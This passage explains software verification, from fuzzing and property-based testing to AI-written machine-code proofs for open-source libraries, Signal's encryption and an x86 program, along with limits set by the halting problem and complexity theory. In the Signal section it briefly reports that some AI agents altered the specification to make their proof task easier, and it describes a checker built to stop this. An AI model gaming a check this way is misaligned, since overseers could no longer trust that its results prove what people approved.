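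Fuzzing tries inputs that a tester would never think of. A new kind of fuzzer that appeared in 2014 recorded which parts of the program each input reached, kept the inputs that caused new behaviour, and altered those further. It and its successors found many problems in SQLite, even though the project had long focused on full coverage. But even running 500 million cases a day without a failure doesn't establish a failure rate for ordinary use, since most of the inputs are deliberate nonsense. Attempts at proof have also found bugs in heavily fuzzed code.

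A fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but it needs a standard for comparison to detect a wrong answer. SQLite's developers run 7.2 million queries on SQLite and on other databases and compare the answers. They also create rare conditions on purpose. To test what happens when memory runs out, they run an operation repeatedly, making the first request for memory fail, then the second, and so on, until the operation finishes without reaching the planned failure.

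In property-based testing, the tester writes a general rule that the program should satisfy, and a tool generates inputs to find one that breaks it. For sorting, the rule might be that no item in the output is larger than the next. A routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy this rule, but even a partial specification can expose faults, so a tester can begin before the rest is written.

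Finding good rules takes time and knowledge of the code. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read Python software and its documentation, looked for rules the code was supposed to follow, and wrote tests for them with the Hypothesis library. When a test failed, the agent assessed whether the code or the test was at fault before writing a report.

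The researchers ran it on 933 modules from 100 popular packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 50 reports from the 80% that Claude had scored highest. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% worth reporting to the developers. Because the sample was small, the true share of real bugs could be from 42% to 70%. The two reviewers also often disagreed at first. Claude then ranked all the reports with an improved scoring guide. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 were real bugs and 17 were worth reporting.

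The whole run cost $5,474. Maaz and colleagues estimate the cost at about $10 per real bug, assuming that 56% of all reports were right. That percentage comes from a sample that excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of reports, so the actual cost per bug was probably somewhat higher, but still very low compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

One of the bugs was in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. Because of rounding errors, a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with no negative values sometimes returned negative numbers. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* explains that the agent's suggested fix was wrong, but the researchers wrote a better one, which NumPy's maintainers accepted. In another package, the agent tested the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday and found years in which it apparently didn't. The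 maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because the dates came from a different calendar. The agent had found a real conflict between the code and a sensible rule, but only the maintainers could say which was right.

Even with a good rule, a tool that picks inputs at random is unlikely to hit a rare fault. The verification company Theorem has tried to reduce this problem and demonstrated its method on the top-K bug. According to Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug*, the method needed only a high-level specification of top-K and did not use Anthropic's code for reproducing the fault. One rule for any correct top-K routine is that it must always include the most likely token among those it returns.

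Theorem combines property-based testing with partial evaluation, which fixes some of a program's inputs and works out in advance whatever it can from them. Ordinary random testing needs about 1,000 times as many tests to find a bug that is 1,000 times rarer. Theorem reports that the computing its method needs grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so each tenfold drop in frequency adds about the same amount of work. That would remove much of the computing behind the 3/p rule, but it does so by reasoning about the program's structure, which is already a form of analysis. Theorem also knew which routine had failed, so finding unknown bugs of this kind before users do would be a stronger demonstration.

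Similar caution applies to Antithesis, which sells a testing system and used it on the SQLite bug after the bug became public. A simple program that wrote data and copied the log at the same time triggered the fault within 15 minutes, and the corrected version passed. The test checked ordinary rules, such as that no saved data may disappear. This suggests better control over timing could have exposed the bug years earlier, although Antithesis knew which part of SQLite to test.

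### Faults that nobody had thought to specify

The top-K bug is also a good argument for testing by execution, because a run on the real chips tests the program, the compiler and the hardware together. The fault was in the compiler, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. A proof about Anthropic's source code would normally have assumed that the compiler was correct, so it could have been valid while Claude kept losing its most likely token.

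Running a system can also reveal a problem before anyone has written a rule against it. When Tailscale installed the first SQLite version that fixed the corruption, its monitoring reported damage in 13 databases. The new version rounded numbers converted from text slightly differently, so some stored indexes no longer matched the values calculated from the data. Tailscale had first tried the new version on a few servers, but none held a timestamp that the change affected, so the problem appeared only when the company ran the new version on all its data. SQLite's developers then withdrew the release.

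### When tests are enough

Tests can be enough when the acceptable failure rate is high enough to measure and the tests are a fair sample of the work. Suppose a company can tolerate an error in one invoice out of 10,000. It would need about 30,000 error-free runs on invoices sampled from its real customers, using the version it plans to release and the machines that will run it. Something independent of the program would have to check the totals. If the company then changes the program or starts selling in a country with different taxes, the earlier test results no longer fully apply.

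The number of clean runs on ordinary data can't show that software is safe from an attacker, who can look for one bad input and then use it every time. To show that, testers would need evidence that a determined search for bad inputs has covered the possibilities.

A passed test also shows more if the dangerous conditions are known to have arisen during it. Tailscale had already mistaken a period without failures for a sign that the bug was gone, so its engineers added a warning that would appear whenever the two operations behind the corruption overlapped. Two months later the warning appeared and the database was intact, which showed that the fix had worked under the conditions that used to cause the corruption.

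## Whether mathematics rules out verification by analysis

Only reasoning can cover the inputs that no test has tried. Long-established mathematical theorems limit such reasoning, but they don't prove it impossible, despite what people sometimes claim.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. No single method can do this correctly for every program and input, a result that goes back to a 1936 paper by Turing.

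To prove this, suppose a program H can read any program together with its input and always report correctly whether the program would stop. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H reports that the program would stop, and stops at once otherwise. When D is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

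Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to all non-trivial behavioural properties. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

No tool can decide, for every program, whether it returns the right absolute value for every input. Suppose such a tool existed. To test whether an unrelated program P ever stops, one could write a second program that runs P, discards the result, and then returns the correct absolute value of its own input. The second program is correct only if P stops, because otherwise it never returns an answer. By checking the second program, the tool would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

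Neither theorem is a reason to prefer running a program to analysing it. If P stops, running it will eventually show that. But if P is still running after a year, the tester can't tell whether it will stop a minute later. The argument about H also applies to an AI model that reads code, since the model is itself a program.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a method that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A method can exist if it lacks any one of these properties, and every method in use lacks at least one.

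People who prove software correct work on particular programs, and they don't need a universal method to show that the square-root routine described earlier must stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished determining whether each of trillions of programs halts. These were all the five-state Turing machines (very simple imaginary computers) that use two symbols and start on a blank tape. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps, and the participants checked the result in Coq, a proof assistant.

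A particular program can still be extremely hard to analyse. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers a, b and c and a power n greater than 2 such that

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ,

and stop if they find any. This program never stops, but knowing that requires Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. No amount of running could have settled it.

Assuming that Lean never proves anything false, some programs run forever but have no Lean proof that they do. If every such program had a proof, a computer could determine whether any given program halts by running it while listing every valid Lean proof, until either the program stopped or a proof that it runs forever appeared. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

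Such programs are unlikely to matter for ordinary software. Someone who writes a sorting routine usually has a reason to think it works, and a formal proof is a complete version of that reason. This is an observation about programmers, not a theorem, and it may not hold for systems nobody wrote line by line, such as trained neural networks.

Programmers can also make a design easier to prove. If a language requires a fixed limit on how many times each loop repeats, every program in that language stops. The Linux kernel accepts small programs from users, but it first analyses each one and rejects any that its checker can't show to be finite and to use only permitted memory. The checker also rejects some harmless programs, which is tolerable because their programmers can rewrite them more simply. Like a false alarm from a sound static analyser, such a rejection means only that the tool couldn't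 prove the program safe.

The halting theorem applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, and if a program that takes no further input returns to an earlier state, it will repeat forever. A checker could therefore determine whether the program halts by following it until it stops or repeats a state. This check would eventually finish, but one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, so it could take far longer than the age of the universe.

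### When analysis costs as much as running

Each additional bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, a problem known as state explosion. A memory of 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A model checker that visits states one at a time therefore quickly becomes impractical as memory grows.

An invariant avoids the problem by describing many states at once. The statement r² ≤ N holds in every state the square-root routine can reach, however large N is. To check an invariant, a tool looks for a state in which the invariant holds but fails after the next step. The tool still has to search a huge number of states, but a good one can rule out large groups of them together.

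Analysis can also take a lot of computation when there is only one run to predict. Hartmanis and Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965, showing that computers can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. No general method can therefore predict the result of every t-step program in far fewer than t steps.

This argument adds a time limit to the one about H. Suppose a predictor needs only about √t steps to find out whether a program will print 0 or 1 within t steps. A program could then run the predictor on its own code and print the opposite of the prediction. With a limit of a million steps, the predictor would finish after about 1,000, leaving the program plenty of time to make the prediction wrong. A predictor that needed the full million steps would not lead to this contradiction, because the program would run out of time before it could print anything.

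Many programs do have shortcuts. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time performs about a billion additions, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, almost immediately. Someone has to notice the pattern behind such a shortcut, and the theorem guarantees that some programs have no such pattern.

When an engineer wants the result of one long computation and nobody knows a shortcut, running it may be the most efficient way to get it. This is a real argument for execution, but a limited one, because verification usually concerns all inputs. A function with two 32-bit inputs has 2^64 possible runs, so a proof that took as much computation as a million runs would still take far less than running them all.

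### A multiplier and a hash function

The number of possible inputs is a poor guide to how hard a design is to analyse. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years, but proving that a simple multiplier works is not much harder than school arithmetic.

The circuit does long multiplication in binary. To multiply 13 by 11, it uses the fact that 11 = 8 + 2 + 1 and adds 13 × 8, 13 × 2 and 13 × 1 to get 143. In general, it goes through the digits of the second number b from the right, and for each 1 it adds a copy of the first number a, shifted the appropriate number of places. The invariant is that after i digits

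total = a × (the number formed by the last i digits of b).

The equation holds at the start, when both sides are zero. Each step preserves it, because a digit of 1 in the next place adds a × 2^i to both sides and a 0 adds nothing. After 64 steps the total is a × b.

The proof also has to show that the circuit adds correctly. Adding one column involves two binary digits and a carry, which makes eight cases, few enough to check individually. If every column is right whenever the carry into it is right, then the whole sum is right by induction from the first column to the last, even for numbers with a million digits.

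A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 binary digits. Its designers wanted to make it infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, and no publicly known analysis does much better than trying inputs one after another. That search would take about 10^77 attempts on average, or around 10^60 years at a billion attempts a second.

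SHA-256 is a short program, and people can prove other things about it. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, proved in 2015 that a widely used C version computes exactly the function in the official standard. The difficulty is specific to working backwards from an output, because the designers removed any pattern that would help someone do so.

An attacker could use this to hide a fault. Suppose a program erases the disk if the SHA-256 fingerprint of its input equals a stored value. The attacker chose a secret input and stored only its fingerprint. Random tests have practically no chance of hitting the secret input, and a proof tool can't find it either. But a careful reader would wonder why the program compares a fingerprint with a fixed value and then erases the disk. A sound static analyser would also raise an alarm, because it couldn't rule out that the erase command will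 run. The owner can reject the program for either reason without finding the secret input.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many questions fall between the multiplier and the hash function, and nobody has established how hard they are. Verification tools often turn such questions into a logic problem called satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem has true-or-false variables and a list of rules they must satisfy. In the version called 3-SAT, each rule lists up to three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", at least one of which must hold. To verify a circuit, an engineer produces a SAT problem that has a solution exactly when some input makes the circuit violate its specification. A solution is a counterexample, while a proof that no solution exists shows that the circuit meets its specification for every input.

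With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. Researchers found faster methods than trying them all, but every known method still took exponential time on the hardest problems. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the record in August 2026 as roughly 1.307^n steps. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with about 10^30 for trying every combination.

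The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that this exponential growth is unavoidable. If it is true, then for some constant c greater than zero, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems. Under a stronger version, SETH, the best possible running time approaches 2^n as the maximum rule length grows.

In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted both. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a less important factor, its running time is at most

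2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with an algorithm that also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input. Both companies produced Lean proofs, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later.

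The result removes the support for many claims that particular problems must be slow to solve. ETH implied, for example, that finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other takes exponential time. Fortnow points out that such claims may still be true but now need another argument. The same applies to the claim that any verification tool based on SAT must take exponential time on some problems. The new algorithm is still slower than any fixed power of n, so a weaker claim of the same kind could still hold.

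It doesn't provide a fast tool, partly because the fraction shrinks so slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and C set to 1, the fraction is still 0.97 for a million variables and falls to 0.13 only at 2^10,000 variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the faster of the algorithm's two versions just tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (rules), which is more than any computer could store.

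Translation into 3-SAT is another obstacle. The usual method adds a variable for every gate in a circuit, and a straightforward 64-bit multiplier has about 24,000 gates but only 128 input bits. Even a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent was a hundredth of the number of variables would need about 2^240 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every pair of inputs. Fortnow describes the same effect in well-known problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, where the translation creates so many variables that the faster algorithm gives no improvement.

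Practical SAT solvers use a different method, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable and follows the consequences. Suppose it guesses that A is false, and one rule then forces B to be true while another forces B to be false. The solver concludes that A must be true and records this as a new rule, which eliminates half of all combinations. When several guesses together cause a conflict, the solver works out which ones and rules out that combination for the rest of the search. *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning and its application to classical planning* (Vanhove, 2024) explains that SAT problems from industry tend to have structure that makes them efficiently solvable in practice.

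These solvers were useful even when almost everyone believed ETH, because the hypothesis concerned only the hardest problems. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice. The refutation of ETH removes one theoretical objection to the idea that proof will replace testing, but it doesn't make any proof easier to produce.

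### P versus NP and what greater intelligence could change

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. SAT is in NP, and a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

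Whether P = NP matters for verification because, as Fortnow notes, if P = NP a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. In principle, it could also find the attacker's secret input in the SHA-256 example. But a method that is efficient in theory could still be too slow to use if it took n^100 steps.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The proof shows that computing one particular formula, the permanent of a grid of numbers, takes more of these operations than any fixed power of the grid's size. Ordinary programs can do things that such calculations can't, and Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that settling P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

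People believe P ≠ NP partly because many have tried and failed to find a fast method for SAT. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) acknowledges that this isn't mathematical evidence. Similar failures had made ETH look safe. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove assumptions such as SETH in the near future. Ten years later, AI systems disproved such assumptions. This weakens any argument that some kind of analysis is infeasible because nobody has managed it, including arguments about hash functions.

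Rice's theorem, the time hierarchy theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem are different because they have been proved. The argument about H doesn't depend on how capable H is. For any AI model that runs on a computer and always gives an answer, someone with a copy of it could in principle write a program that the model analyses incorrectly. A more capable model could analyse that program correctly, but someone could write another program that it gets wrong.

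Greater intelligence helps most with verifying particular programs, where the work is finding an invariant or noticing a pattern like the one in the multiplier. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and he writes that he did not imagine it would find the proofs itself within five years. If AI keeps improving at this, the programs that remain hard to analyze will increasingly be those that were designed to be hard or have no pattern to find.

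An attacker can deliberately write programs that are hard to analyze, as the SHA-256 example shows, and may have a capable AI model to help. But a software buyer can require a proof of safety with every program and reject any that arrive without one. The seller, who should know why the program is safe, then has to do the hard work of proving it.

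## What AI systems have proved about real software

In October and November 2026, three groups published AI-written proofs about compiled programs. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem proved that test programs built from 123 open-source libraries can't crash on any input below a certain size. Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The security company Zellic proved a smaller result about the kind of program that most PCs and servers run.

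All three groups worked on machine code, and a proof about machine code applies to the program that the processor runs. In de Moura's zlib example, an AI agent had first rewritten the library in Lean, so the theorem applied to the new version and not to the C library that people use.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Most open-source libraries have no formal specification, so Anthropic and Theorem made specifications from existing tests. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each participating project needs at least one entry point, a short function that receives some bytes and passes them to the library. The fuzzer calls this function with each new input. For an image library, the function might try to open the bytes as a picture file.

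A fuzz test passes if the program survives the inputs that the fuzzer happened to try. The theorem uses the same entry point but covers every input up to a limit:

For every sequence of bytes shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

The number of such sequences has more than 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the area set aside for the data. An assertion is a check that programmers add to stop the program if one of their assumptions is false. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's proof checker accepted them for 239 entry points. The whole project took a few weeks.

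Using fuzz tests avoids most of the difficulty of writing specifications, but the theorem covers only what the test's entry point exercises. If the entry point opens pictures but never saves them, the proof doesn't cover the code for saving.

A proof about the source code would have had to assume that the compiler was correct, which was false in the case of the top-K bug. A processor is also easier to describe than a programming language. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives this as a reason to work on machine code, because with a simpler model, less has to be taken on trust.

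A proof about machine code is much longer than one about C. In C, a programmer can refer to a list and its length by name. In machine code these are numbers at certain addresses, and the proof has to show that no other part of the program overwrites them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The total was about 180 million lines, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Length doesn't measure the achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, which is a far stronger property than not crashing.

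### Bugs that blocked the proofs

A program that can crash has no valid proof that it can't, so every such bug stops the proof somewhere. Suppose a library copies a name from a file into a space of 256 bytes, one byte at a time, until it reaches a zero. If i is the position of the next byte, counting from 0, the prover has to show that

i < 256 at every write.

This is true of the first write, when i = 0. Each round adds 1 to i, so after 256 rounds i is 256, and the prover must show that the program then stops. If the code never compares i with the size of the space, the prover can't show this, because it can't rule out the case in which i is 256 and the next byte isn't zero. A file with a name of at least 257 bytes produces that case and breaks the program.

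Proofs also get stuck when the code is correct. Another part of the program may already reject names longer than 100 bytes, in which case the prover only has to add this fact to the invariant. Running the program on a 257-byte name quickly shows whether the bug is real. If it is, someone has to fix the code before the proof can be completed.

Fuzzers are especially likely to miss faults that need a large input, because they favour small inputs, which run faster. Suppose a program reserves 256 bytes of memory for each item in a file and stores the total as a 32-bit number. With 16,777,216 items the total is 2^32, which wraps around to zero, so the program reserves no memory but still writes the items. Even at one byte per item, such a file is nearly 17 MB long, so a fuzzer that sticks to files of a few kilobytes will never find the fault. An attempt to prove the program safe has to cover the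 multiplication for every possible number of items, so it fails at that step.

OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One error let libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, write past the end of its reserved memory (a buffer overflow). Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

This is unusually direct evidence about the limits of testing, because the proofs started from the same entry points as the fuzzers. It is weaker evidence that proofs were needed to find the bugs, because Claude had to study the code closely to write a proof and might have found many of the same faults just by reading. Category Labs, which develops the blockchain Monad, has some evidence against this possibility. Its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs that leading AI models missed in the company's trials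 and that formal verification exposed, but this is one company's experience with its own code. A fair comparison would give the same model the same computing budget with and without a proof checker.

### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

A library that read 1.5 as 15 would satisfy the theorem as long as it didn't crash. In a separate study of such errors, called logic bugs, Anthropic researchers tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Even if such a search finds many bugs, it doesn't show that none remain.

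The theorem also doesn't show that a repaired library still does its job. Claude patched some libraries before proving them safe, and a patch that made a library reject every file would make the proof very easy. Someone has to run the library's ordinary tests or read the patch to rule this out. The theorem also doesn't hold for users who still have the unpatched version.

Anthropic and Theorem modelled each program as running alone in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built in. The proof therefore doesn't cover problems with multiple threads, library code loaded at run time, or hardware faults. A theorem of this kind would have missed the old SQLite bug for two separate reasons. The bug needed two connections acting at a particular moment, and it corrupted data without causing a crash.

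The proof also applies only to RISC-V, an open and comparatively simple instruction set. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem as acknowledging that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". A fault in the source code usually affects every processor, so the RISC-V proof is good evidence about the other versions. It doesn't prove them correct, because C leaves the result of some operations undefined, and a compiler for a different processor can treat these operations differently.

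Claude's results on a random sample of libraries would also be useful. The 123 libraries are roughly an eighth or less of the projects in OSS-Fuzz, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for some targets that Claude could not prove. The 239 theorems show that such proofs are possible for many libraries, but they don't give a success rate for software in general.

Claude also proved some properties stronger than the absence of crashes. One proof shows that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for zlib's data format. The specification could require correct behaviour in this case because the standard described it.

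Another proof concerned an interpreter that Claude wrote in Rust for part of the Python language. A tool called Verus checked that the interpreter matched a formal description of how CPython, the usual version of Python, behaves. Python has no official formal definition, so such a description can itself be wrong, and comparing the interpreter with CPython itself required running programs on both. OpenNET reports that the two gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The other results, about 850, were all known edge cases.

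### Signal's encryption

A proof about a secure messaging program has to account for an attacker who is trying to break it. Signal protects messages partly by changing its keys constantly. In simplified form, the program applies a one-way function like SHA-256 to the current key to get the next one, then deletes the current key. An attacker who steals a key can't work backwards to earlier ones, so older messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. The attacker could still compute later keys, so the two phones regularly mix in new random secrets to lock the attacker out again. Cryptographers call this recovery post-compromise security.

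None of this helps if the program fails to delete an old key. Cryptographers had analysed Signal's protocol before, but a proof about the protocol assumes that the code follows it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe their proofs in *AlphaProof Code* as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. They worked on libsignal, Signal's reference implementation, compiled for AArch64, the instruction set of most smartphones.

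An AI agent wrote the specification in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, using a formal description of what each AArch64 instruction does. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed that it proved the specification people had approved. This rule guards against agents changing the specification to make their task easier, as Spiwack's agent sometimes did.

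The result was about 6.5 million lines of proof. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the count as "over three million", so the exact number doesn't mean much. The roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description matter more, because the proof checker can't check whether they are right. They are nearly three times as long as the seL4 kernel, and a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read them once.

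Chaudhuri and colleagues used two kinds of security proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so the attacker can intercept, copy, reorder and recombine messages but can't decrypt anything without the key. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any efficient program. It shows that the attacker has only a tiny chance of success unless one of the underlying mathematical problems is easier than cryptographers believe. The computational proof is closer to a real attack, but it depends on unproved assumptions about how hard those problems are.

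The computational proofs cover the secrecy and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, all against attackers with ordinary computers. Signal also wants to stop attackers who record messages now from decrypting them with a future quantum computer. The only proof against that threat is symbolic, and it covers the handshake, in which two phones first agree on a shared secret. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) draws this distinction.

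The program in the proof was a small command-line tool that used libsignal to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. The theorem therefore doesn't cover group chats or the phone app. It also leaves out key generation, which is a serious omission. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty change to OpenSSL in the Debian operating system left only 32,768 possible keys of each common type and size, so an attacker could try them all. A messaging program with that fault could still satisfy every theorem about what happens after it has its keys.

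Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested whether their specification was strong enough to detect real bugs. They put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the system proved that each version violated a symbolic security theorem. These proofs are better evidence than a failed search for a security proof, which might only mean that the agents stopped searching too early. A specification that missed both bugs would have been useless, but detecting them is limited evidence of its strength, because two bugs are a small sample and people had already found and understood both.

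### Programs for ordinary PCs

x86 is the instruction set of most PCs and servers. Leip describes how Zellic and its partner V12 set out in mid-September 2026 to prove properties of x86 programs that use glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. By the end of October they had a proof that covers a complete run of one such program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits.

Much of the difficulty comes from code that the programmer never sees. Before a C program reaches its first line, glibc prepares memory and chooses versions of common routines to suit the processor. On x86 with glibc, this start-up typically uses about ten times as many different instructions as it does on RISC-V with musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used. One routine, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions in musl, while the version that glibc chose on Zellic's machine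 has 316, including 45 jumps.

Under the theorem, every run that completes start-up ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck during start-up, though the theorem limits what it can write to the screen before then. Zellic assumes one particular processor, because on a different one glibc could choose routines that the proof doesn't cover. It also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Like the RISC-V programs, this one has a single thread and all its library code built in, whereas most Linux programs load glibc when they start.

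Zellic's result is therefore narrower than Anthropic's, but it shows that AI-written proofs can succeed on the more complicated processor and C library for at least one program. The RISC-V work left that in doubt because its processor and C library were chosen for their simplicity. The next program should also take less work to verify, since it can reuse the description of the processor and the proofs about start-up, which every program on that machine needs.

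### Benchmarks that AI systems have outgrown

Tegmark and colleagues published 12,504 small vericoding problems in September 2025 to measure this ability. Each problem gives a formal specification, and the model must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Language models at the time solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Rust with Verus and 27% in Lean. The tools account for part of the difference, since Dafny's verifier finds many proof steps automatically, while Lean usually requires the user to supply more of the proof.

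Progress since then has been fast. Verina is a set of 189 programming problems in Lean, and when it appeared in 2025, the best general-purpose model completed fewer than 5% of the proofs in one attempt. Logical Intelligence reports on its *Aleph Prover* page that its own system, Aleph, scores 100% and Harmonic's system, Aristotle, scores 96.8%. On 100 tasks from real software projects, Aleph scores 94%, Aristotle 69% and Gemini 3 Pro, an older general-purpose model, 65%.

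A full score on Verina means that the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best systems. Its tasks were also never very similar to the work on libexpat or Signal. In a benchmark, someone has already written a specification, and the program usually fits on a page. With an existing library, the AI system has to understand code not written with proofs in mind, and it may have to repair that code first. The 100 tasks from real projects are closer to this kind of work, and the wider gap between systems on them suggests that they are harder.

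Programmers can write new code so that it is easy to prove correct, as Microsoft does for SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning an algorithm from a published standard into a formal specification. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust program into Lean, and AI agents help prove that the translation matches the specification. The proof can use the program's own variables and types, so it avoids much of the detail of machine code, but users have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

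### How much work was left for people

The DeepMind project took four weeks and Anthropic's took a few weeks, whereas seL4 took about 20 person-years of proof work. Calendar time indicates how long people waited for a result, but it exaggerates the saving because hundreds of AI agents can work at once, each using paid computing power.

Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, ran an experiment that isolates the human part better. He used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs in which two parts could make conflicting changes to the same data. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI. That makes the work about four or five times faster.

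Claude repaired proofs after changes, applied a successful pattern to similar cases and handled routine steps. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and the argument about function calls took two days. Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models have since surpassed them. Months later, DeepMind's agents searched for proofs autonomously, so some of what Sergey did probably no longer needs a person.

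People still decided what to prove. In the Signal project, they guided and approved the specification, and the agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review. At that rate, people would review 10,000 lines of a million-line program. Tolmach and Klaus argue that some of the effort is useful even without a finished proof, because testers can check the real program's answers against a formal model.

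These projects also had unusually expert teams. Anthropic's report has 15 authors, including Nickolai Zeldovich and Jason Gross, who worked on machine-checked proofs for years before language models could write them. DeepMind's team included the cryptographer Jonathan Katz. An ordinary software company has nobody who would notice that a theorem about Signal omits key generation or could judge whether the omission matters.

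The programs were also well suited to proof. Most of them take some data, process it in a single thread and finish. Nearly all software should avoid crashing, and compression and encryption have stronger requirements that can be drawn from published standards or decades of research. For programs like these, cost is no longer a convincing reason to dismiss proof. The evidence doesn't yet cover systems such as an online shop or a hospital's appointment system, where many users change the same data at once and most of the rules are known to the staff but not written down.

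### A trial that would settle the matter

SQLite would be a good test of whether proof scales to ordinary software. It has about 155,000 lines of C, many programs can use the same database at once, and its developers release new versions several times a year. Its most important guarantee is also easy to state. Once SQLite confirms that it has saved data, the data stays saved, even if another program is writing or the power fails. The bug that corrupted Tailscale's databases violated this guarantee, so an attempt to prove the guarantee for the old code should fail at that bug.

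A convincing trial would include several programs of this size, chosen before anyone knew which were easy, and report the failures as well as the successes. The programs' regular developers would write and review the specifications with AI agents but without a team of proof experts. They would keep the proofs up to date through a year of releases and record their computing costs and the hours they spent.

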